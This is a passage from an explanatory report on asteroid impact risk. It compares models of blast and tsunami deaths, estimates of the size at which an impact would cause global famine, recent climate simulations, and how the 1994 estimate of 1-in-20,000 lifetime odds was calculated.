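| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 12% |
| More than 1 million | none | 2.8% |

A 50-meter asteroid would kill about 2,000 people on average, but only about one in ten such impacts would kill more than 1,000. A 200-meter asteroid would be hardly more likely to kill anyone, because it would be about as likely to fall in the ocean. If it did kill people, it would usually kill far more than a 50-meter asteroid would.

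With the impact rates they assumed, Stokes and colleagues calculated that an impact on land would kill at least one person about every 1,500 years and more than 10,000 people about every 3,400 years. The second interval is only about twice as long because few settlements are both small and isolated. In their calculations, asteroids about 70 to 200 meters across caused most of the impacts that killed more than 10,000 people. Larger asteroids kill more people per impact but hit too rarely to cause as many of these disasters.

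For a given size, all of these impacts had the same speed, density and strength. The next generation of models drew these properties at random in Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with different random inputs to find the range of possible results.

In 2017, Rumpf and colleagues simulated 50,000 impacts with random locations, speeds and angles, and repeated the simulation for asteroids up to 400 meters across. In their model, the chance of death falls gradually with distance from the impact, rather than dropping to zero at the edge of a circle of destruction. This let them compare deaths from wind, pressure, heat, tsunamis, flying debris, earthquakes and the crater itself.

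The smallest asteroids that killed anyone were 18 meters in diameter, and they killed through wind and heat. Pressure alone became deadly at 40 meters. For impacts on land, wind and pressure together caused more than 60% of the deaths at every size, and heat caused less than 30%. Debris caused at most 1%, and the crater and the earthquake each caused 0.2% or less. More than half of the impacts by asteroids smaller than 60 meters killed nobody. The deadliest small impact killed about 10,000 times as many people as the average one of its size.

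Mathias and colleagues simulated 30 million impacts and also varied the density and strength of the asteroids. They needed so many because a single hit on a large city can distort the average number of people affected. Even after 2.7 million impacts by asteroids of 40 to 60 meters, the average was up to 6% away from the expected value. In all four size ranges, up to about 300 meters, the most likely number of people affected was zero. Using the real population map instead of an even spread of people left the average unchanged but made the worst cases about ten times as bad.

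Mathias and colleagues counted everyone exposed to damaging pressure or third-degree burns as "affected" rather than estimating deaths, reasoning that survivors inside the area would roughly balance deaths outside it. They also found that asteroids up to 65 meters across together pose a one-in-a-million annual chance of affecting at least 10,000 people, the threshold they had set for deciding how large an asteroid must be to matter.

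The current version of the model counts people more finely, by dividing the damaged area into four zones (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026, *Introduction to Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*). It counts 10% of the people where windows shatter, 30% where damage to buildings is widespread, 60% where most houses collapse, and everyone where destruction is complete. Heat can also define a zone if it does equivalent harm over a larger area, but blast is the main hazard for most asteroids too small to have global effects.

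Researchers also use this model for exercises in which officials practice responding to an invented asteroid. In *PDC19 Impact Exercise* (Wheeler, Mathias and colleagues, 2019), the object was about 65 meters wide and heading for a strip of the United States between eastern Nebraska and the mid-Atlantic. It affected an average of 146,000 people, with a range from zero to 11.5 million. This average is more than ten times the figure from Morrison and colleagues' rule for the same 15-megaton energy, mainly because every possible impact site was in or near a populated country.

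### How well do the models agree?

The table compares average deaths per impact at the asteroid sizes Stokes and colleagues used. The averages cover impacts anywhere on Earth, including in the ocean. The figures for Morrison and colleagues are half of what their rule gives, because the rule covers only half of Earth's surface. Those for Rumpf and colleagues come from curves they fitted to their results.

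| Diameter | Energy | Morrison and colleagues | NASA (2003) | Rumpf and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8 MT | 3,900 | 2,000 | 7,300 |
| 125 m | 122 MT | 25,000 | 45,000 | 19,000 |
| 200 m | 490 MT | 62,000 | 75,000 | 42,000 |
| 315 m | 1,950 MT | 156,000 | 167,000 | 160,000 |

The simple rule holds up surprisingly well. The estimates nearly agree for 315-meter asteroids but differ by a factor of almost four for 50-meter asteroids, where a small change in the height of the explosion can determine whether anyone dies.

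Some of this agreement is accidental. The three calculations use different world populations, and only Rumpf and colleagues include tsunamis. The rule and the NASA study both rely on data from nuclear explosions, so they could share an error. Rumpf and colleagues estimated that their averages could be wrong by a factor of two for small asteroids and by about 30% to 45% for larger ones.

The maps matter more for comparing countries. In 2016, Rumpf and colleagues calculated 261 possible impacts by 69 known asteroids and added up the risk to each of the 40 most populous countries. The correlation between a country's population and its share of the risk was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They left out tsunamis, and including them would raise the share of the risk for countries with crowded coasts.

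### Can smaller airbursts do as much damage as Tunguska?

Mark Boslough and David Crawford, who estimated only 3 to 5 megatons for Tunguska, challenged the comparison with nuclear bombs. A bomb's blast spreads equally in all directions from one point, whereas an asteroid releases energy along its path, and the hot gas keeps moving downward after the object breaks up. Their simulations showed that an asteroid therefore produces a stronger blast at the ground than a bomb of the same energy exploding at the same height.

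If 4 megatons did the damage at Tunguska formerly attributed to 15, the two-thirds rule needs a new calibration, but only for airbursts. The area destroyed by a given amount of energy and the number of deaths would both be larger by a factor of (15/4)^(2/3), or about 2.4. Objects as small as about 30 meters could also be dangerous, and these are much more common than 50-meter ones.

Mathias and colleagues allowed for this effect indirectly, by assuming that all of an asteroid's energy goes into the blast. Some of the energy actually goes into heat and light, and one earlier study had assumed that only half feeds the blast. They used all of it because this better matched detailed simulations of moving explosions, and they described the result as a worst case.

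Wheeler and Mathias (2018), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Tunguska-scale Asteroid Impacts*, simulated 50 million impacts and found that many combinations of size, speed and strength could produce an event like Tunguska. Larger asteroids were more likely than small ones to be responsible, even though they hit Earth less often. A small asteroid does that much damage only under unusual conditions, which limits how far the lower energy estimate should raise the expected number of deaths.

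### Tsunamis

Asteroids hit the ocean more than twice as often as they hit land, so waves could in principle be more dangerous than the blast. Scientists have disagreed about the danger from waves more than about any other effect of medium-sized impacts.

Early estimates of the death toll were very high. Morrison and colleagues used calculations in which a 1,000-megaton impact in deep water, from an asteroid about 250 meters wide, sends a 5-meter wave 1,000 kilometers across the ocean. The wave becomes 10 to 40 times as high in shallow water, and a 100-meter wave would flood a flat coastal plain up to 22 kilometers inland.

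They then estimated that 400 million people live within reach, somewhat less than 10% of the world population at the time, based on about 100,000 kilometers of coast with a flat plain 20 kilometers wide and 2 people per hectare. One impact would affect at most about a tenth of the coast, so they set an upper limit of 1% of the world population. They guessed that an average ocean impact of 1,000 to 100,000 megatons would kill about 10 million people. An impact of 10,000 megatons on land would kill about 1 million.

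In 2000, Steven Ward and Erik Asphaug published estimates of how often waves of different heights would reach the coast. Steven Chesley and Ward combined the wave model with data on coastal populations and assumed about one-fifth as many impacts as Ward and Asphaug had. They found that most of the danger came from waves only a few meters high that would flood a kilometer or less of land. Averaged over time, such waves would flood the homes of 182 people a year, with a range of 59 to 379. Asteroids of 200 to 400 meters accounted for more than half of that number. Stokes and colleagues used Chesley and Ward's results in the 2003 study for NASA.

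Other scientists argued that most of these waves would weaken before reaching the shore. In a 1968 study for the US military, William Van Dorn and colleagues found that waves from nuclear explosions would probably break far out on the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that surrounds most continents. Waves from an explosion are much shorter from crest to crest than those from an earthquake, so they break in deeper water. In 2003, the planetary scientist Jay Melosh argued that asteroid waves would also break far from shore and cause little damage.

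Donald Korycansky and Patrick Lynett tested the idea with computer models. In 2005 they confirmed that the waves break offshore, but in 2007 they pointed out that broken waves can still flood some land. The effect also doesn't protect coasts without a shelf. The National Research Council considered the question unsettled in 2010. It reported a calculation by Alan Harris that had lowered the estimated number of tsunami deaths, but warned that the reduction might not be justified.

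Flooding also kills a smaller share of the people exposed than blast does. Chapman (2004) noted in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* that only about 10% of the people in a flooded area have died in past tsunamis, because of warnings and evacuation, so he divided the number of people exposed by ten. By the NASA study's figures, a 250-meter asteroid floods the homes of about 1.1 million people per impact on average. If a tenth of them die, the toll is about 110,000, almost the same as the average of 106,000 from blast. Without the correction, the estimated toll from tsunamis at this size would be about ten times the toll from blast.

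Newer models mostly support the lower estimates. In the simulations by Rumpf and colleagues, tsunamis caused 70% to 80% of the deaths from ocean impacts but only about 20% of all deaths, because the average impact on land was about ten times as deadly. They explained that the depth of the sea limits a wave's initial height, the wave shrinks as it spreads, the continental shelf weakens it further, and the water reaches only a few kilometers inland. Wheeler and colleagues' 2026 version of the NASA model counts at most 10% of the people in a flooded area, depending on the depth of the water.

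Boslough suggested in 2013 that an airburst over the ocean might also raise a wave by pushing down on the surface. *Physics of Meteor Generated Shock Waves in the Earth's Atmosphere* (2018) cites preliminary modeling for NASA that found that too little energy passes from the air to the water to add much to the risk. Since most asteroids below about 150 meters explode in the air, tsunamis are mainly a concern with larger objects and with impacts close to a populated coast.

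At the rates in the 2003 NASA study, with Chapman's correction, asteroids of roughly 50 to 300 meters would kill an average of about 52 people a year, 42 by blast and 10 by tsunami. With the 2003 world population of about 6 billion, this is a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million over an 80-year lifetime. The study's lowest and highest estimates give 26 and 93 deaths a year, or lifetime odds of 1 in 2.9 million and 1 in 800,000. If everyone in the flooded areas died, the central estimate would rise to 143 deaths a year. Accounting for the dip in the number of medium-sized asteroids, which the study did not do, would lower all of these figures.

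### Warning and evacuation

The NASA study estimates blast deaths by assuming that people are at home when the asteroid arrives. A few days' warning would be enough to empty a threatened area, but not to save its buildings. Rumpf and colleagues suggest that people could shelter in basements from a small airburst. Larger impacts would require a full evacuation. People threatened by a tsunami could have several hours to leave even if nobody had seen the asteroid coming, because a wave takes that long to cross a deep ocean.

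The warning time depends on the size of the object and how well astronomers are searching. The National Research Council described a simulation by Paul Chodas and Steven Chesley of a future 10-year survey that finds about 90% of the objects over 140 meters on course to hit Earth. Astronomers would know about most of these a decade or more in advance, which might leave enough time to deflect them. They would usually know about objects of around 50 meters only weeks to months ahead, and more than 10% of those would strike undiscovered. For smaller objects, the warning would be hours to months at most.

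Short warnings are already possible. In October 2008, astronomers discovered an object 2 to 5 meters wide about 19 hours before it exploded over Sudan. False alarms are possible too. Chapman recounts that in January 2004 some experts believed for a few hours that a newly discovered 30-meter asteroid had a 10% to 25% chance of hitting the Northern Hemisphere within days. They were considering a public announcement when an amateur astronomer's observations ruled out the impact.

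Evacuation planners would also have to decide how large an area to clear. Wheeler and colleagues explain that further observations gradually narrow down the possible impact sites, but the asteroid's size can remain uncertain until radar measures it in the last few days before impact. Until then, officials who cleared a smaller area to avoid moving many people unnecessarily would risk leaving others in danger.

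## How large must an asteroid be to kill people worldwide?

An asteroid large enough to darken the sky around the world could kill people on continents its blast never reached, mainly by ruining harvests. Researchers call the size at which this becomes likely the global catastrophe threshold. Estimates from the 1990s range from just under 1 kilometer to almost 4 kilometers. Nobody has observed such an impact, so the estimates depend on climate calculations and guesses about how societies would cope with a sudden food shortage.

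### How an impact dims the Sun

When a large asteroid hits land, it vaporizes along with some of the rock beneath it. The vapor rises to the upper atmosphere, where it cools and condenses into particles. Toon, Bardeen and Garcia (2016), in *Designing global climate and atmospheric chemistry simulations*, studied the debris that the 10-kilometer Chicxulub asteroid left around the world. Particles about a quarter of a millimeter wide would have fallen to the ground within days. Those less than a thousandth of a millimeter wide could have stayed up for a year or more, because they fall very slowly and no rain washes them out of the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.

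Fires from the impact add soot to the atmosphere. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, according to *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, a modeling study of the Chicxulub impact. But because soot is black, sunlight heats it and the air around it. The warm air rises and can carry the soot into the stratosphere, where it lasts for years.

Sulfur comes from the asteroid and sometimes from the rock it hits. In the air it forms sulfate particles, which scatter sunlight but absorb very little of it, so they cool the surface less than the same mass of soot would. A 1-kilometer asteroid would release about four times as much sulfur as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. Toon and colleagues consider that amount modest compared with past eruptions.

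Scientists measure the dimming by optical depth, τ. For particles that are all the same size,

τ = 3Mq / (4ρr)

Here M is the mass of particles above each unit of area, ρ is their density, r is their radius, and q measures how strongly they block light, and is about 2 for particles wider than a thousandth of a millimeter. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), or 37% at an optical depth τ of 1 and 14% at 2. The ground receives more light than this because the particles scatter some sunlight downward.

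Very little dust is needed to dim sunlight worldwide. Spread evenly over Earth, 400 million tons would come to less than 1 gram per square meter. This dust would have an optical depth of about 0.4 if its particles had a radius of one thousandth of a millimeter, and about 2 if they were a fifth as wide, because smaller particles block more light per gram.

With less sunlight, the land cools within weeks and the ocean more slowly. Less water evaporates from a cooler surface, so rainfall declines, and crops lose light, warmth and water at the same time. The particles also heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

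### Why famine could kill more people than the blast

Morrison and colleagues argued that a drop of a few degrees Celsius lasting many months would reduce harvests enough to cause mass starvation, because few nations store a year's supply of food. They associated an impact of 1 million megatons with a stony asteroid about 2 kilometers wide. By their two-thirds rule, the blast would devastate about 1 million square kilometers, or 0.2% of Earth's surface, and kill about 20 million people on average. They estimated 1.5 billion indirect deaths, 75 times as many.

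The difference comes mostly from the area affected. A blast damages one region, while winds in the stratosphere carry fine dust around the world. In *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, Chapman (2001) considered the loss of a full year's agriculture the most dramatic likely effect on modern civilization. He pointed out that people starve even in normal years, when international trade can move food to where it is scarce. Countries ruined in the Second World War recovered partly with help from places that had suffered little damage, but after a global catastrophe there might be no such places.

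### The threshold in the 1990s

Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of the world's population. They set the threshold at 500,000 megatons and expected an impact at least that powerful about once in 500,000 years. They gave a range of 50,000 to 5 million megatons for the threshold, a factor of ten in either direction. Because energy grows with the cube of the diameter, this corresponds to a factor of only about two in diameter.

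Morrison and colleagues based the threshold on dust calculations by the atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and his colleagues. An impact on land with an energy of 10⁵ megatons (MT) would raise enough dust to produce an optical depth of about 1. The effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, with crop losses in at least some regions. At 10⁶ MT, the optical depth would be about 10, less than 1% of sunlight would reach the ground, and crops would fail on a large scale. Toon and his colleagues called the range between these energies a "grey area", and Morrison and colleagues chose a value near its upper end.

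Morrison and colleagues assumed the number of deaths instead of deriving it from these calculations. They used 1.5 billion, a little over a quarter of the world's population at the time, because their definition required at least that many. They acknowledged that it was very difficult to estimate how well society would withstand such a shock.

A few years later, Toon, Zahnle and colleagues (1997) published the full study, *Environmental perturbations caused by the impacts of asteroids and comets*, which described the effects expected in each range of impact energy.

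| Energy | Asteroid diameter | Expected worldwide effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ to 10⁵ MT | 650 m to 1.4 km | Ozone loss and added water vapor, but probably too little dust for major cooling |
| 10⁵ to 10⁶ MT | 1.4 to 3 km | Dust, soot and sulfates may reach an optical depth of about 10 |
| 10⁶ to 10⁷ MT | 3 to 6.5 km | Too little light for photosynthesis |
| Above 10⁷ MT | Over 6.5 km | Fires around the world, and possibly too little light to see |

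They concluded that 10⁵ MT was the lowest energy at which the damage might exceed anything in human history. For the same energy, they give larger diameters than Morrison and colleagues do, such as 3 kilometers rather than 2 for an impact of 10⁶ MT. The studies must have assumed different speeds or densities. Some of the disagreement over whether the threshold is 1.5, 2 or 3 kilometers therefore comes from how the studies convert energy into size.

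The largest physical uncertainty was what fraction of the pulverized rock reaches the stratosphere as fine dust. If the fraction is higher than Toon and colleagues thought likely, impacts below 10⁵ MT could cause serious cooling. The Chicxulub debris had not settled the question. Toon's group and another researcher used different indirect methods to estimate how much fine crushed rock that impact produced, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 10,000.

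The 1997 study also did not simulate the climate in three dimensions. Almost 20 years later, Toon, Bardeen and Garcia wrote that no modern calculation had established how large an asteroid must be to devastate the world if it hits land.

### Harris's curve

Later risk models needed a single threshold. The 2003 NASA study by Stokes and colleagues used 1.5 kilometers. According to the National Research Council, the 1997 work pointed to asteroids of 2 to 3 kilometers, but Stokes and colleagues, like others before them, chose a lower value to be cautious.

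The Council's 2010 report used a curve by Alan Harris that gives the number of deaths for each size of asteroid. The curve jumps at 1.5 kilometers, where an impact is assumed to start having global effects and to kill 10% of the world's population. The assumed death toll then rises with size until it includes everyone for asteroids larger than 10 kilometers.

Harris's curve has a cautious threshold, but the share of humanity killed starts at only 10%, well below the quarter in the 1990s definition. If that share rises in a straight line on a logarithmic graph, it reaches a quarter for asteroids a little over 3 kilometers across.

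The top of the curve has better support. *Baby, it's cold outside*, a climate simulation of the Chicxulub impact, found that sulfates alone would have cooled Earth's surface by at least 26°C on average. Temperatures would have stayed below freezing for 3 to 16 years, depending on how long the sulfates remained in the stratosphere. Ordinary farming could not continue under such conditions, although this does not prove that every person would die.

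Assuming that the death toll jumps suddenly at one asteroid size is a simplification. The Council warned that there may be no well-defined threshold for worldwide deaths, because the effects probably depend on the season and on whether the asteroid hits land, sea or ice.

### Boslough's dissent

Mark Boslough, the physicist whose airburst simulations lowered the estimated energy of Tunguska, served on one of the Council's panels and disagreed with part of its report. In *Minority Opinion*, Boslough (2010) wrote that the best estimate of the threshold was 3 kilometers. An asteroid half as wide has only an eighth of the energy, so a threshold of 1.5 kilometers depends on the climate being very sensitive to dust, death rates being very sensitive to climate, or both.

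Boslough objected mainly to a table of causes of death. An early draft had included the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change, but the steering committee removed it, partly because, it said, no reliable estimate was available. Boslough replied that climate change would also cause most of the deaths expected from large impacts. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* explains that such climate change would disrupt society and lead to starvation, disease and violence. A 2008 poster by Boslough and Harris, quoted in Inkstain's *Quantifying and Thinking About Climate Risk* (2009), attributed about half of the roughly 100 expected asteroid deaths a year to climate effects.

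Once astronomers have searched the sky, the estimated risk depends heavily on the size threshold. Harris told Boslough that astronomers had already found every NEO above 3 kilometers except long-period comets. With a 3-kilometer threshold, Boslough therefore put the best estimate of the chance of an asteroid catastrophe this century at zero. With a 1.5-kilometer threshold, about 30 asteroids remained undiscovered, and the chance that one would hit by 2100 was 0.0005%. This roughly matches a simple calculation in which 30 asteroids, each with a 1.5 in a billion chance of impact per year, give about 0.0004% over 90 years.

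Boslough concluded that the Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year was an upper bound. Half of those deaths come from global effects, and almost all of that half disappears if the threshold for global effects is 3 kilometers, leaving about 45 deaths a year. But the other half could be too low if Harris's reduction in tsunami deaths proves unjustified, so 91 is an upper bound only if the rest of the calculation is right.

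The disagreement about the threshold was smaller than it appears from the dissent, because the Council also described 1.5 kilometers as cautious. A cautious value makes sense for planning a search, since the consequences of underestimating the danger could be enormous. It is less suitable for a table that compares expected asteroid deaths with deaths from malaria or traffic, because it makes the asteroid figure too high if the best estimate of the threshold is correct.

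Baum (2018) is much more cautious. He argues that the threshold is deeply uncertain and may not exist, and proposes that policymakers treat 100 meters as the boundary for global environmental effects. This is a safety margin and does not mean that a 100-meter asteroid is likely to cause a famine.

### Newer climate models

Recent simulations suggest that smaller asteroids could disrupt the climate more than the 1997 study expected. Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *Climatic Effects of Medium-Sized Asteroid Impacts on Land*, simulated a 1-kilometer asteroid hitting land and starting fires. In their simulation, dust remained in the atmosphere for about 3 years and soot for about 10. Sunlight at the surface fell by up to 70%, the average surface temperature by up to 8.5°C, and rainfall by 50%. The ozone layer lost 55% of its ozone, and for several years the ultraviolet index in the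 tropics exceeded 20, well above the 11 that counts as extreme.

This was close to a worst case because it included soot from large fires. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2016 that about 50 asteroids of 1 kilometer have hit Earth since the dinosaurs died out. About 35 would have landed in the ocean and 15 on land, with only about three in tropical rainforest, where fires would have produced the most smoke. (At the impact rates in the newer surveys, all three numbers would be roughly twice as high.)

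An impact in the ocean is less dangerous to harvests. *Ozone perturbation from medium-size asteroid impacts in the ocean* describes simulations of 500-meter and 1-kilometer asteroids falling into the sea. According to a summary by Bardeen and colleagues, the 1-kilometer impact destroyed a significant amount of ozone but hardly changed surface temperature or rainfall. The threshold could therefore be about 1 kilometer on land and considerably higher at sea.

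Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, studied even smaller impacts, by asteroids like Bennu, which is about 500 meters across and has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. They used a climate model that also simulates atmospheric chemistry, crops, wild plants and ocean plankton. In four simulations they added 100 million to 400 million tons of dust to the upper atmosphere, then compared the next four years with a simulation that had no impact.

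They assumed that a 1-kilometer asteroid produces 1 billion tons of fine dust, the upper limit of earlier estimates, and that the amount of dust from smaller asteroids is proportional to their volume. The two middle diameters in the table follow from these assumptions.

| Dust added | Asteroid diameter | Greatest average cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tons | 465 m | 1.6°C |
| 200 million tons | about 585 m | 2.7°C |
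| 300 million tons | about 670 m | 3.4°C |
| 400 million tons | 739 m | 4.0°C |

The highest figure, 4°C, therefore applies to an asteroid with about three times the volume of Bennu. Under the same assumptions, an asteroid 500 meters across would produce about 125 million tons of dust and cool the surface by roughly 2°C.

With 400 million tons of dust, sunlight at the surface fell by up to 28% and rainfall by up to 15%. Plant growth on land fell by 36% at its lowest point, and ocean plankton growth by 25%. More than 90% of the dust had settled after two years, but the cooling lasted more than four. An impact in January had stronger effects than one in June because the dust at first gathered over the Northern Hemisphere, which has more land.

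Global crop yields dropped by about 50% in the northern late spring and early summer, mainly because of losses in East Asia. Yields rose in the autumn as western Europe produced more, so the loss over a whole year would be smaller than 50%. Dai and Timmermann did not estimate how many people would die.

The simulations could understate the cooling because they left out soot and sulfur, or overstate it because they used the upper limit for dust and spread it over half the planet from the start. The model became unstable with more than 500 million tons of dust, the amount expected from an asteroid about 800 meters wide, so the simulations could not include impacts near the 1.5-kilometer threshold.

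Models disagree particularly about how much soot would cool the world. Dai and Timmermann cite simulations of nuclear war in which about 27 million tons of soot cooled it by around 4°C. A 1-kilometer asteroid could produce about that much soot if it hit a forest. But *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* reports that 20 million tons caused no more than 0.5°C of cooling, and 200 million tons only 2 to 3°C. The models may differ in how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how long it stays there.

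The newer simulations suggest that 1.5 kilometers is a less cautious threshold than it seemed in 2010, at least for impacts on land. But they do not show that a 1-kilometer asteroid would kill a quarter of humanity, because nobody has measured how a modern food system responds to such sudden cooling.

### Food stocks and emergency food

The number of deaths depends on how much food people have stored and how they share it. As an invented example, suppose the harvest falls by half for one year and the world has three months of food in storage. The harvest supplies 50% of normal consumption and the stores supply another 25%, which leaves a shortage of 25%. If everyone received an equal share, people would live on three-quarters of their usual food. If some people kept eating normally, a quarter of the population could be left with nothing. A second bad year would be worse, because the stores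 would be empty.

The same impact could therefore cause widespread hunger or more than a billion deaths. Chapman describes two opposing views. In the first, civilization is fragile because people depend on specialized technology and international trade, and a breakdown could lead to war and the deaths of most of the world's population. In the second, people would cooperate, as they often have in past disasters, and use shelters and other preparations.

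Chapman suggests that with a decade's warning, countries could grow and store enough food to outlast the darkness. That much warning is realistic for an asteroid that surveys have already found, but not for a long-period comet that astronomers discover only months before it hits.

Dai and Timmermann suggest that blooms of diatoms, a type of microscopic algae, could relieve some of the food shortage. In their simulations, plankton began to recover within about six months, and iron in the falling dust later fertilized large diatom blooms that lasted at least three years in the Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific. But people do not normally eat diatoms, so the benefit would depend on whether the blooms fed fish that fleets could reach. The blooms were largest when the dust was 40% iron, which would require an unusually metal-rich asteroid. The model may also exaggerate the blooms, because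 it includes only one type of the tiny animals that eat diatoms.

### How much does the threshold change the estimate?

Expected deaths depend strongly on the threshold. If every impact above it kills a quarter of the world's 8 billion people, or 2 billion, and smaller impacts have no global effects, then changing the threshold changes only how often such deadly impacts occur.

The National Research Council puts the average interval between impacts at 700,000 years for a 1-kilometer asteroid and 30 million years for a 5-kilometer one. A straight line between these points on a logarithmic graph gives the intervals for the sizes in between. Dividing 2 billion deaths by the interval gives the expected deaths per year.

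| Threshold | Average interval | Expected deaths per year | Odds over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 2,900 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 1.5 km | 1.8 million years | 1,100 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 2 km | 3.5 million years | 570 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 3 km | 9.1 million years | 220 | 1 in 455,000 |

Raising the assumed size threshold for worldwide deaths from 1.5 to 3 kilometers reduces the background risk by 80%, from 1,100 to 220 expected deaths a year. The impact intervals that Toon and colleagues published in 1997 give almost the same reduction, 82%, although they imply that impacts of each size happen several times as often.

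Asteroids between 1.5 and 3 kilometers would still kill people near the impact. At 20 million blast deaths each, they would add about 9 expected deaths a year. Even if each killed 100 million people, the most that Morrison and colleagues expected from a tsunami, they would add only about 45. Both figures are far smaller than the 880 deaths a year removed by the higher threshold.

The reduction is smaller if larger asteroids kill a larger share of people, as they do in Harris's curve. If the share rises steadily on a logarithmic graph from 10% at 1.5 kilometers to 100% at 10 kilometers, impacts above the 1.5-kilometer threshold cause roughly 900 expected deaths a year. Raising the threshold for global effects to 3 kilometers reduces expected deaths by a little more than half, to roughly 400 a year. The higher threshold excludes the most common asteroids, but under this assumption they are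 also the least deadly.

A lower threshold for impacts on land would raise the estimated risk. If asteroids of 1 to 1.5 kilometers caused a global famine only when they hit land, about 30% of them would cause one. At 2 billion deaths each, these impacts would add an average of about 520 deaths a year to the 1,100 expected with a 1.5-kilometer threshold. The lifetime odds of dying in an impact would rise from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 60,000.

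## How was the 1994 figure of 1 in 20,000 calculated?

The odds of 1 in 20,000 come mostly from the assumption that an asteroid or comet kills 1.5 billion people twice every million years. The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the estimate in *Nature* in 1994. The full arithmetic is in a companion book chapter they wrote with the risk researcher Paul Slovic.

### Earlier estimates

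In July 1981, NASA held a workshop on asteroid and comet impacts in Snowmass, Colorado. Chapman belonged to a small group there that tried to express the danger in terms people could compare with other natural hazards. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) explains that NASA never released the report, mainly because the workshop's chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, was too busy with other work to finish it.

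Some of the results appeared in a late-1980s conference abstract, *Risk to Civilization*. In it, Chapman and Morrison reported that workshop members had put the chance of an impact destroying civilization at about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a lifetime (which implies a lifetime of only 50 years). They stressed that the annual chance could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. When they compared this risk with the risks from car accidents and tornadoes, they assumed that the impact would kill everyone.

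In June 1991, The New York Times published odds of 1 in 6,000 that came from Chapman and Morrison's work. The Globe and Mail explained the calculation that December. An asteroid about 1.25 kilometers across hits Earth once in 300,000 years on average, and Chapman and Morrison assumed that it would kill everyone. The chance of dying this way in the next 50 years was therefore

50 / 300,000 = 1 in 6,000

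The newspaper's columnist, Stephen Strauss, objected to the assumed death toll. He wrote that most scientists expected 10 to 20 million deaths worldwide, about 1 million of them in North America, which would make the odds 1 in 1.6 million. But Morrison and colleagues later estimated that the blast alone from a 2-kilometer asteroid would kill roughly 20 million people, so Strauss's figure probably left out famine. Chapman told the newspaper that the most likely number of asteroid deaths in the next two centuries was zero.

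Meanwhile, Congress had asked NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids, and Morrison chaired the committee that wrote the resulting Spaceguard report in 1992. In a chapter called *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, the committee assumed that a global catastrophe happens once in 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity:

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 2 million a year

For a world population of 5 billion, this comes to 2,500 expected deaths a year, and the committee put the American share at 125. It warned that such averages are artificial for events this rare. Strictly, they apply only if the population and the death rate from other causes never change.

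### The calculation

Morrison and colleagues kept the interval of 500,000 years and assumed 1.5 billion deaths per impact:

1.5 billion / 500,000 = 3,000 deaths a year

The world population was then about 5.5 billion, so the annual risk was 1 in 1.8 million, which they rounded to 1 in 2 million. They then added deaths from tsunamis caused by large ocean impacts. The text gives these as "hundreds per year", and a table lists them as 300 followed by a question mark.

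Together, the two causes account for 3,300 deaths a year, an annual risk of about 1 in 1.67 million. Over 75 years, the risk is 1 in 22,000. Lifespans from 70 to 80 years give risks between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 21,000, which all round to 1 in 20,000. Ignoring tsunamis and starting from 1 in 2 million a year would give 1 in 27,000 over 75 years, which rounds to 1 in 30,000.

The 1994 figure is lower than the 1991 figure mainly because it assumes a smaller death toll. Applied over 75 years instead of 50, the 1991 method would give a risk of 1 in 4,000. Lengthening the interval between impacts from 300,000 to 500,000 years lowers the risk to 1 in 6,700. Assuming that an impact kills 1.5 billion people rather than everyone lowers it to 1 in 24,000, and adding tsunamis raises it to 1 in 22,000.

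### Why impacts just above the threshold dominate

Morrison and colleagues also estimated the expected deaths from each size of impact.

| Type of impact | Diameter | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion high in the atmosphere | Under 50 m | Fewer than 1 |
| Similar to Tunguska | 50 to 300 m | 20 |
| Larger regional impact on land | 300 m to 2 km | 30 |
| Larger regional impact in the ocean | 300 m to 2 km | 300 (very uncertain) |
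| Just above the global threshold | 2 to 4 km | 3,000 |
| Mass extinction | Over 4 km | Fewer than 300 |

Impacts just above the threshold cause more than 80% of the total. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs account for only about 50 deaths a year.

Below the threshold, larger impacts kill more people but are rarer, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In Morrison and colleagues' table of intervals, an impact with ten times the energy happens about a quarter as often. By their two-thirds rule, its blast kills 10^(2/3), or 4.6, times as many people. Land impacts in each tenfold range of energy therefore add a similar number of deaths, roughly 10 to 15 a year.

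At the threshold, famine raises the death toll to around 1.5 billion. Larger impacts are increasingly rare, and even one that killed everyone alive would kill less than four times as many people. Expected deaths therefore peak just above the threshold.

The draft chapter's tables disagree about annual deaths from impacts of 10 million to 100 million megatons. The table of intervals puts these impacts about 4 million years apart, which would mean nearly 1,400 deaths a year if each one killed all 5.5 billion people. The table of deaths gives a limit of 300. The lower number is more plausible, because the National Research Council's later interval of 30 million years for a 5-kilometer object gives about 180 deaths a year.

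The estimate for Tunguska-like impacts had also changed since the Spaceguard report, which put it at 150 deaths a year. The committee had assumed that such an impact destroys 5,000 square kilometers, about seven times the area that the two-thirds rule gives for Tunguska. Dividing 150 by seven gives 21, almost exactly the newer estimate. Using 150 instead would barely change the total.

### The range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000

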